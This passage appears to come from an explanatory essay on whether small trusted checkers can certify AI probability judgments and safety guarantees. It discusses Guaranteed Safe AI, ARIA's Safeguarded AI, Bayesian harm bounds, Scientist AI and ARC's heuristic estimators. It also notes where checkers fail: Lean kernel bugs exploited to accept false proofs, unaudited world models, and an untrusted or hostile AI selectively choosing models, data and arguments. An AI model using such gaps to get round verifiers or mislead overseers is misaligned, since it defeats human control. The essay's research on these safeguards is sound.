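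The program could instead ask the language model for the 0.6 and the 0.2. As with the 0.71 in the gardener's trace, a checker could confirm the arithmetic, but not that 0.6 was a reasonable answer.

### A Lean certificate for a patent claim

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this division of labour to patents and explicitly follows the de Bruijn criterion. A product infringes a patent claim only if it has every feature, or "limitation", that the claim lists. In Koomullil's design, machine-learning software splits the claim into limitations and scores how well each one matches the product's documentation. Lean then checks a certificate for the calculation that combines the scores.

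Each score is a weighted average of two measures of text similarity, one based on shared words and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning. The system rounds the score to four decimal places and passes it to Lean as an input. The proof relies only on the score being between 0 and 1.

Koomullil gives a small example from a claim about computer memory:

| Limitation | Weight | Match score | Depends on |
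|---|---|---|---|
| Printed circuit board | 0.3 | 0.90 | Nothing |
| Memory devices mounted on the board | 1.0 | 0.87 | Circuit board |
| Devices organised into ranks | 2.0 | 0.82 | Memory devices |

A limitation counts only if everything it depends on scores at least 0.65. All three count here, so the coverage is (0.3 × 0.90 + 1.0 × 0.87 + 2.0 × 0.82) / 3.3, or 84.2%.

If the software had scored the memory devices at 0.60 instead of 0.87, the third limitation would no longer count and coverage would fall to 26.4%. Lean would accept a certificate for either figure. In the full example, which has 15 limitations, a different reading of the claim's terms lowers one score to 0.58 and three others to zero.

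Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator whose user is responsible for the inputs. The paper treats the list of limitations, their dependencies and their weights as unverified. Its Lean proofs address the coverage calculation, while most of its theorems about other legal questions are sketched informally. The only case study is synthetic, with no court decision to compare against.

Koomullil argues that this conditional guarantee is still qualitatively stronger than anything a purely probabilistic system offers. That is true of the arithmetic, but the arithmetic isn't the difficult part of patent analysis. The 84.2% figure is a weighted average of text similarities, not the probability of infringement, and a certificate could make it look more authoritative than it is.

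### Testing a scorer from outside

If a checker can't verify a language model's probabilities, people can at least test whether those probabilities obey the law of total probability. Potash did this in October 2026 by giving the same 1,590 prompts to each of seven models.

In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt includes some of the sources' track records. Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers are consistent:

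0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

In the table, the residual is the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers. The error is the direct answer's distance from the truth. Both are measured in log-odds.

| Model | Average residual | Average error | Correlation between them | Average error when the residual was at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
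| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The rank correlations are partly a matter of logic, because if two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong. But the test doesn't show which one. When the residual was above 0.5, Gemini's implied answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku.

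Asking again helps with some models. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but GLM's gaps mostly changed when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging several answers would shrink them, while Gemini's gaps persisted. Longer reasoning made no clear difference for any model when Potash compared different wordings of the same question.

Even the consistent answers in the last column had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. For the textile plant, a model could wrongly put the chance that the newspaper is careful at 0.9 and the chance of closure at 0.14. These answers would pass the consistency check perfectly, because 0.9 × 0.114 + 0.1 × 0.374 is 0.14, but the correct probability of closure is more than twice as high. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI's fast, direct predictions to be "potentially incoherent", but making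 them consistent would not rule out this kind of error.

Models were least consistent on the items most like a historian's evidence. These items described the sources only in words and linked several claims. The average residual on them was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On the simpler items that stated every number, no model averaged more than 0.06.

People can also score a model's forecasts by waiting to see what happens, such as whether the textile plant closes. But no later event is likely to settle why the conservatives gave way on the tax, so people may never be able to score the 75% probability a model gives that explanation.

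## Which proposals for safer AI depend on such a checker?

Several proposals for safer AI would let a powerful system act only after a checker accepts evidence that harm is unlikely. People would have to trust the checker, as well as the description of the world and the definition of harm that the evidence relies on, but they would not have to understand or trust the system itself.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

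*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a guarantee, ideally a proof certificate, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The AI system itself can remain an opaque neural network.

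Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the grades.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: a natural-language rule that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
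| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at Level 8 or above. They consider Level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that nobody could read. This is the de Bruijn criterion applied to safety, but it covers only the verifier. Language models could supply a world model by writing probabilistic programs. Dalrymple and colleagues would grade such a model at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it, and they expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty.

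### A certificate for a greenhouse robot

Suppose a neural network controls a robot that removes seedlings infected with a fungus. In the world model, an outbreak starts with one infected seedling. Each event after that is either a removal, with probability 4/5, or a new infection, with probability 1/5, and the outbreak ends when no infected seedlings remain. The specification allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that an outbreak ever reaches ten seedlings.

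The certificate is a formula that gives each state a score. When k seedlings are infected, the score is 4ᵏ/4¹⁰. The checker confirms three facts:

- The score is never negative.
- The score is 1 when ten seedlings are infected.
- The score doesn't rise on average. A new infection multiplies it by 4 and a removal divides it by 4, and 1/5 × 4 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, 4/4¹⁰, or 1 in 262,144. The robot therefore meets the specification in this model, however long an outbreak lasts. Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale, and checking this one takes a line of arithmetic.

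The certificate proves nothing about the real greenhouse. If the next event is actually a new infection one time in three, the chance of reaching ten seedlings is 1 in 1,023, about 100 times the limit, but the certificate is still valid. It would also be valid if the robot crushed healthy seedlings, because the specification doesn't mention them.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed extending proof-carrying code to much of the world's powerful technology. Graphics processors would run only programs that carry a proof that they comply with agreed rules. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would require proofs too. AI systems would discover the algorithms and write the programs and proofs, while people, with AI help, would keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs would generally not be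 neural networks, which look too messy to verify.

They argue that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof is reliable and takes little computation. The first claim is true of mathematics, but a checker is software and can have bugs. In 2026, people using AI systems exploited bugs in Lean's kernel to make it accept proofs of false statements, and a hostile superintelligence would presumably find such bugs faster.

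Their examples also differ greatly in how hard the specification is to write. It is fairly easy to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but much harder to specify a biochemical design system that releases only designs "provably safe for humans", because this requires a model of human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

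### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system run something like an electricity grid or a supply chain only within proven limits. Frontier AI models would help write a mathematical model of the grid, train the controller and search for a proof, which a formally verified checker would check. Teams of people would have to audit the mathematical model, because every guarantee would rest on it.

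The programme, with Bengio as its Scientific Director, had three areas: tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million for the machine-learning work, but abandoned that plan in late 2025 and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

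ARIA then switched to cybersecurity and cancelled the next phase of applications in physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She still wants AI systems to do the searching while "the checker stays small and trusted". She points out that trust then concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

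The results ARIA has highlighted are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams that are defining languages for world models and for certificates that a computer can check efficiently. Staton leads one of these teams, and another studies supermartingale certificates. In early December 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page for security software that has machine-checked proofs and that a separate team would try to break. It had not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

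### Bounding harm with plausible theories

A Bayesian approach keeps many world models instead of choosing one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of these models is correct, though it is unknown which. If an action is safe enough under the most pessimistic model, it is also safe enough under the correct one. But including every absurd model would block almost every action, so Bengio and colleagues use only models that remain plausible given the data.

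Suppose the gardener is considering a new fungicide. Three theories started with equal priors, and the data so far give these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the fungicide kills the seedlings |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 1% |
| Risky | 9% | 30% |
| Deadly | 1% | 100% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 4.6%. If Risky is true, this is far too low.

In the paper's main theorem, theories are ranked by posterior, and a theory is kept if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped as data arrive. The highest chance of harm that any remaining theory assigns is then an upper bound on the true chance.

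The proof also uses Ville's inequality. When a theory is true, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't rise on average, so its posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior.

For 95% confidence in the fungicide example, α has to be just under 1/60 (5% of 1/3). Deadly's posterior of 1% is below that, so only Mild and Risky remain, and the bound is 30%. For 99% confidence, α has to be under 1/300. Deadly's posterior is above that, so Deadly stays and the bound is 100%, which gives the gardener no information.

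Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm, which here is Risky. With enough data, the chance of harm under that theory is an upper bound on the true chance, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

Both results assume that the true theory has a positive prior and that someone can compute the posteriors. The main theorem also requires a lower bound on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and each extra bit halves the prior, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so theories with almost no support could still block an action.

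Some theories also make identical predictions until it is too late to prevent harm. For example, one theory might define harm as actual damage and another as recorded damage, and no data can distinguish them while the records are accurate. A small enough α keeps both theories, so the bound can still warn against tampering with the records if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten actions, 1,024 theories and an explosion whenever a reward was too high. With a low α, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the theories. This is only modest support for the method, since the game has few enough theories to calculate every posterior.

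If the theories were probabilistic programs with certified likelihoods, a small checker could rank them. Blocking an action would be easier than approving one, because one plausible theory that predicts harm is enough to block it. To approve an action, the checker would also have to rule out plausible theories that nobody had submitted.

### The Scientist AI safety argument

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the Predictor also acts as a safeguard. The system withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. This safeguard could fail if the Predictor consistently underestimates harm.

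Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks at any one level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one network in a billion were dangerous and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because the training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

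This theorem is about the training process, so it can't certify the particular network that comes out. It also measures harm by the posterior instead of by what is true. If the data contain no sign that a fungicide is deadly, a Predictor that approves it can count as safe. The paper leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The design relies on a good approximation to the posterior, but no certificate shows that a given answer is close to it.

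### What a small checker would cover

| Proposal | What the checker could confirm | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI and Safeguarded AI | The system meets the specification in the world model | The world model is accurate and the specification covers the harms that matter |
| Provably safe systems | Each program's proof is valid | The hardware behaves as specified and the rules are the right ones |
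| Bounds from plausible theories | The likelihoods, the ranking and the highest chance of harm among the submitted theories | The true theory is among them and α is low enough |
| Scientist AI (2026) | The arithmetic in an explanation trace, and the theorem if someone formalises it | The Predictor's individual probabilities and the values of C and R |

### The world-model objection

Critics argue that the hard part is getting a correct world model, which generally doesn't exist for physical and social systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible and warns that a revision to physics could make a proof irrelevant. It also quotes the broader claim that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments.

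Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate in the conditions that matter, and that a specification can require a system to stay within them. But they doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Instead, they would list a set of possible behaviours and require a proof that covers all of them.

In the greenhouse, the score 2ᵏ/2¹⁰ works for every chance of new infection up to 1/3, even if the chance changes from one event to the next. But the guarantee weakens from 1 in 262,144 to 1 in 512, which no longer meets the specification, so the checker would reject the robot even if the true chance were 1/5 and the robot were safe enough.

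A guarantee can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues would multiply the guarantee by (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this factor is about 90%. The remaining 10% matters far more than any doubt about the proof, and the checker can't verify ε, because it is a judgment.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside a neural network, where people couldn't audit it. A dangerous system also needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. They make a stronger point when they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, since a world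 model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

The most convincing reply is to start with narrow domains. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a defined set of driving scenarios, monitoring whether the assumptions still hold, and switching to a simpler backup system if they don't. Ammann cites an earlier US defence programme in which formally verified software components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter. ARIA chose cybersecurity mainly because it is urgent, but the world model is also much simpler there because it mostly has to describe computers and what an attacker can do to them.

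Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to scientific models in fields such as epidemiology, climate and economics. She suggests that the target of verification for these models may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Consistency would be easier to check, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong, as with the language models Potash tested.

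## Why does the de Bruijn criterion transfer poorly to probabilistic judgment?

A kernel can accept a proof from an untrusted source because the proof's validity depends only on the proof itself, the axioms and the statement. A probability also depends on how the world behaves, what else people know and which theories they have considered. This raises five objections to a kernel for probabilities, each with at least a partial reply.

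### No definition settles a true probability

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, compare checking a proof with checking a probability. Whether a text proves a statement follows from the definitions of the logic, so a program can check it. The true probability of rain tomorrow depends on the weather, so Kim and Kang conclude that no verifier exists for it. Seeing whether it rains wouldn't reveal that probability, because it might rain whether the true value was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9.

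Many outcomes are more informative than one. If 700 of 1,000 seeds germinated, the likelihood ratio would favor theory B over theory A by about 10³⁴ to 1. Ville's inequality implies that so large a ratio would almost never occur if A were true. Data can therefore refute a claimed probability but can't establish one. To conclude that the next seed has a 70% chance, the gardener must assume that it resembles the first thousand, which is already a claim about true probabilities. Kim and Kang call this kind of reasoning circular and don't count it as learning.

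Very little counts as learning by that standard. Their own example of a learnable probability is the frequency of a given sentence in a finite record of everything a group of people has said or written. Finding that frequency requires only counting, and they leave open how to handle sentences that never appeared in the record.

A better reply is that the gardener's 56% is the posterior that follows from two theories, two priors and ten outcomes, not an estimate of a true probability. Whether it is correct is as much a matter of definition as whether a proof is valid. Kim and Kang's objection applies to the claim that an eleventh seed really has a 57% chance of germinating, but not to the claim that 57% follows from the gardener's assumptions.

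### New evidence can overturn a correct calculation

Adding premises never invalidates a proof, but adding evidence can make a likely theory unlikely. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap therefore argued that people should base a probability on everything relevant that they know, which he called the requirement of total evidence.

Suppose the gardener sowed five trays and reported only the one where the most seeds germinated. Under theory B, each tray has its own germination rate. The evidence is now that seven seeds germinated in the best of five trays.

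Under theory A, a tray has at most seven successes with probability 968/1024 and at most six with probability 848/1024. The best of five trays therefore has exactly seven successes with probability (968/1024)⁵ − (848/1024)⁵, or 0.365. Under theory B, every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so this probability is (8/11)⁵ − (7/11)⁵, or 0.099. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.365 / (0.365 + 0.099), or 79%. Theory B does worse than before because its germination rates vary so much that the best of five would usually have more than seven successes.

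| Why the gardener reported this tray | Probability of seven under A | Probability of seven under B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the only one | 0.117 | 0.091 | 56% |
| It was the best of five | 0.365 | 0.099 | 79% |
| It was the worst of five | 0.00015 | 0.0048 | 3% |

Every step of the original calculation was right, and a checker that saw only the tray would certify 56% in all three cases.

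The gardener can fix this by including the selection rule in the program's observation model, and a checker could then certify 79%. But this relies on the gardener to disclose the rule, because a certificate wouldn't show that four trays were missing. If gardeners had to list every tray in a public register before sowing it, as medical researchers register clinical trials, a checker could confirm that a report covered all the registered trays, though it still couldn't detect unregistered ones.

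### There is no agreed prior or language

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general prior for theories written as programs. Like Bengio's suggested prior for Scientist AI, it halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length. Changing the programming language changes a theory's length by at most a constant, because a program can be converted by attaching a translator of fixed length.

That constant can be large. If the translators between two languages are 100 bits long in each direction, the prior odds between two theories can differ by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The usual reply is that evidence keeps growing while the constant stays fixed. When 70% of seeds germinate, each seed provides about 0.12 bits of evidence for B over A, so about 1,700 seeds would cancel this difference.

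More data can't separate theories that have made identical predictions so far. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same likelihood, although they disagree about emeralds first examined after 2030.

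The posterior odds between these two theories equal the prior odds, which depend on the language. If defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" takes 30 extra bits, Solomonoff's prior favours green by about a billion to one. In a language where "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" are the basic words, "green" needs the longer definition, and the odds could be a billion to one the other way.

Scientists could agree on one language in advance, much as most Lean users accept the same three axioms. This would stop an author from choosing a language that favours a particular theory, but it wouldn't show that the language was the right one. The choice matters less in mathematics. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle have different logics, yet nobody expects Fermat's Last Theorem to be provable in one and refutable in another.

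A checker can also certify a result for a range of priors. If the prior for theory A is anywhere from 20% to 80%, the posterior after the gardener's ten seeds is between 24% and 84%, which tells us little. If 70 of 100 seeds germinated, the same range of priors gives a posterior for A below 1%. When the evidence is strong, people who disagree about priors can accept the same certificate.

### A theory nobody proposed gets no weight

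A mathematician can prove a statement by splitting it into cases, but the kernel accepts the proof only if it includes a proof that the cases cover every possibility. Bayes' rule doesn't require a proof that the list of theories is complete. It divides all the probability among the listed theories, even if the best one is missing.

Suppose the gardener's first seven seeds germinated and the last three failed. Theory C, which nobody has proposed, is that the packet held good seeds on top of dead ones, with every number of good seeds from 0 to 10 equally likely. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/11, compared with 1/1024 for A and 1/1320 for B. If all three theories had equal priors, C's posterior would be 98% and A's would fall from 56% to 1%. Even with a prior of 1%, C's posterior would be 51%.

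Checking the original calculation would not reveal that theory C was missing, but testing how well A and B fit the data might. Under both theories, all 120 ways of arranging seven successes among ten seeds are equally likely, so all seven successes come first only one time in 120. A checker could run this test without being given theory C. But every other arrangement is just as unlikely, so someone has to choose which pattern counts as suspicious before looking at the data. A standard set of tests would catch only the patterns that people had anticipated.

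Solomonoff's prior avoids the problem in principle, because it gives every computable theory some weight, but no algorithm can compute the resulting posterior.

A more practical reply is to certify likelihood ratios instead of posteriors. The tray favours A over B by 1320 to 1024 whether or not C or any other theory is on the list. But a ratio shows only which of two theories did better. To decide what to do, the gardener needs to know how likely the outcomes are, which depends on all the plausible theories.

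### Small errors add up

A proof step is either valid or invalid, and a thousand valid steps make a valid proof. But approximate probabilities can all be nearly right and still combine to give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a program computes the likelihood of 1,000 observations as a product, and each factor is 1% too high. The result is about 21,000 times the correct value. If the errors were randomly high or low, they would mostly cancel, and the result would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. A checker can't assume that the errors are random when the program's author may be hostile.

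Even the simplest rule of logic is hard to apply to probabilities. From X and Y, a kernel can infer "X and Y", and it can do so a hundred times without introducing error. But if each of a hundred claims has a 99% probability, the probability that all of them are true could be anything from 0 to 99%, depending on how the claims are related. If they are independent, it is about 37%.

The standard remedy is to carry proven bounds through the calculation, so that accumulated error produces a wide interval instead of a false answer. To keep the final likelihood within 1%, the program above would need to compute each factor to within about 0.001%. That is easy for explicit formulas, but not for methods such as MCMC, whose errors often have no known bound.

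### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians also use arguments that fall short of proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether a program could evaluate such arguments the way a kernel checks proofs. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use the method to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail catastrophically.

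They want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that would take a statement and any number of arguments and return a best guess that further arguments could change. Its default rule would be the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance of both.

The first example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. We can use the rule to estimate how many there are below a million. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

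The two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, but it would be 4/9 if the two were independent, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. Smaller corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes bring the total correction factor to 1.32 and the estimate to about 8,250. The correct count is 8,169.

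The same reasoning predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example from Fermat's Last Theorem. The presumption of independence implies that, with probability 1, there are two positive cubes that add up to a third. This is false, but the algebra that shows why is far from obvious.

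Other heuristic predictions have been right. If each whole number up to N were equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, independently of the rest, the two groups would typically differ in size by about √N. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the difference growing essentially no faster than this. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

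Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues consider the sum of three unknown numbers, each either 1 or −1. With no other information, the best estimate is 0. A proof that the first number is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if the other two are −1, the correct sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. With a longer list of numbers, a dishonest author could reveal only those that move the estimate in the desired direction.

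A debate between two opposing authors doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 of 300 hidden numbers are 2 and the other 200 are −1. The total is 0, and so is the initial estimate. One debater reveals fifty of the 2s, and the other reveals fifty of the −1s. The estimate is now 50, because each revealed 2 raises it twice as much as each revealed −1 lowers it. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the estimator would have to consider how the debaters chose their arguments, just as the gardener's readers need to know why they are seeing this tray. The de Bruijn criterion is valuable because a proof can be checked without knowing how it was chosen.

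In 2022 no known estimator met all of the basic requirements. One candidate tracks means and correlations through a calculation and treats any correlation it hasn't computed as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and X and Z each have a correlation of 0.9 with Y. If the method sets the correlation between X and Z to zero, it estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative.

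*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and found obstacles to achieving this in two test problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then adopted a more concrete goal, to predict a neural network's average output at least as well as random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the appeal with a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the catastrophe's probability, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million runs. But if the events always happened together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher than this estimate.

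Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for simple networks with random weights. Their method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. They also conjecture a bound on the squared error that grows with depth. In the version of the method that tracks averages and pairwise correlations, doubling the number of layers quadruples the bound.

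Trained networks are the real target, and they are harder because training gives their weights structure that an estimator must account for. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind.

### Certificates with conditions attached

The strongest reply to all these objections is that mathematics depends on unchecked judgments too. In their follow-up paper, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) point out that every theorem relies on a sound verifier, a consistent logic and definitions that mean what people intended. A proof that a computer system is safe needs only one further condition, that the formal model matches the system people run.

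On this view, a checker of probabilities should certify conditional statements, such as "given theories A and B, equal priors and this sequence of ten outcomes, the posterior for A lies between 0.56 and 0.57". This is a theorem whose proof a kernel can check, and it remains true whatever the gardener learns later. If the tray turns out to be the best of five, a different theorem becomes relevant, with the selection rule among its assumptions and a posterior between 0.78 and 0.79.

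This reply answers much of the objection about priors, because the certificate states the prior and readers can reject it. A single theorem can also cover many assumptions. Take the larger tray, in which 70 of 100 seeds germinated. Whether it was the only tray, the best of five or the worst of five, the evidence favours B over A by at least 100 to 1. If the prior for A is between 20% and 80%, the posterior for A is therefore below 4%. A gardener and a sceptic who disagree about the prior and the selection rule can still agree that B did much better than A.

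But people can't drop the conditions as freely as they can in mathematics. A mathematician who accepts the axioms can state Fermat's Last Theorem without mentioning them and use it in any later proof. Even if a gardener accepts the theories, the priors and the data, the gardener can drop them and say that A has a probability of 56% only if nothing else the gardener knows is relevant, and the kernel can't check that.

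Conditional certificates are also harder to combine. A proof can safely use the same theorem twice, but counting the same data twice distorts a posterior. Suppose each of two certificates gives a tray's result as seven successes out of ten and the posterior for A as 56%. The combined posterior is 62% if the certificates describe different trays, each with its own germination rate under theory B, but remains 56% if they describe the same tray. A checker would need reliable records of where the data came from to know which posterior is correct.

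Kang and Kim note that mathematicians can treat the conditions behind a theorem as shared background, without re-examining them each time. The match between a model and a real system can't be treated this way, because attackers will test it on the system itself. Theories from an untrusted AI would need similar scrutiny, since the AI could choose the model, the data and what to leave out.
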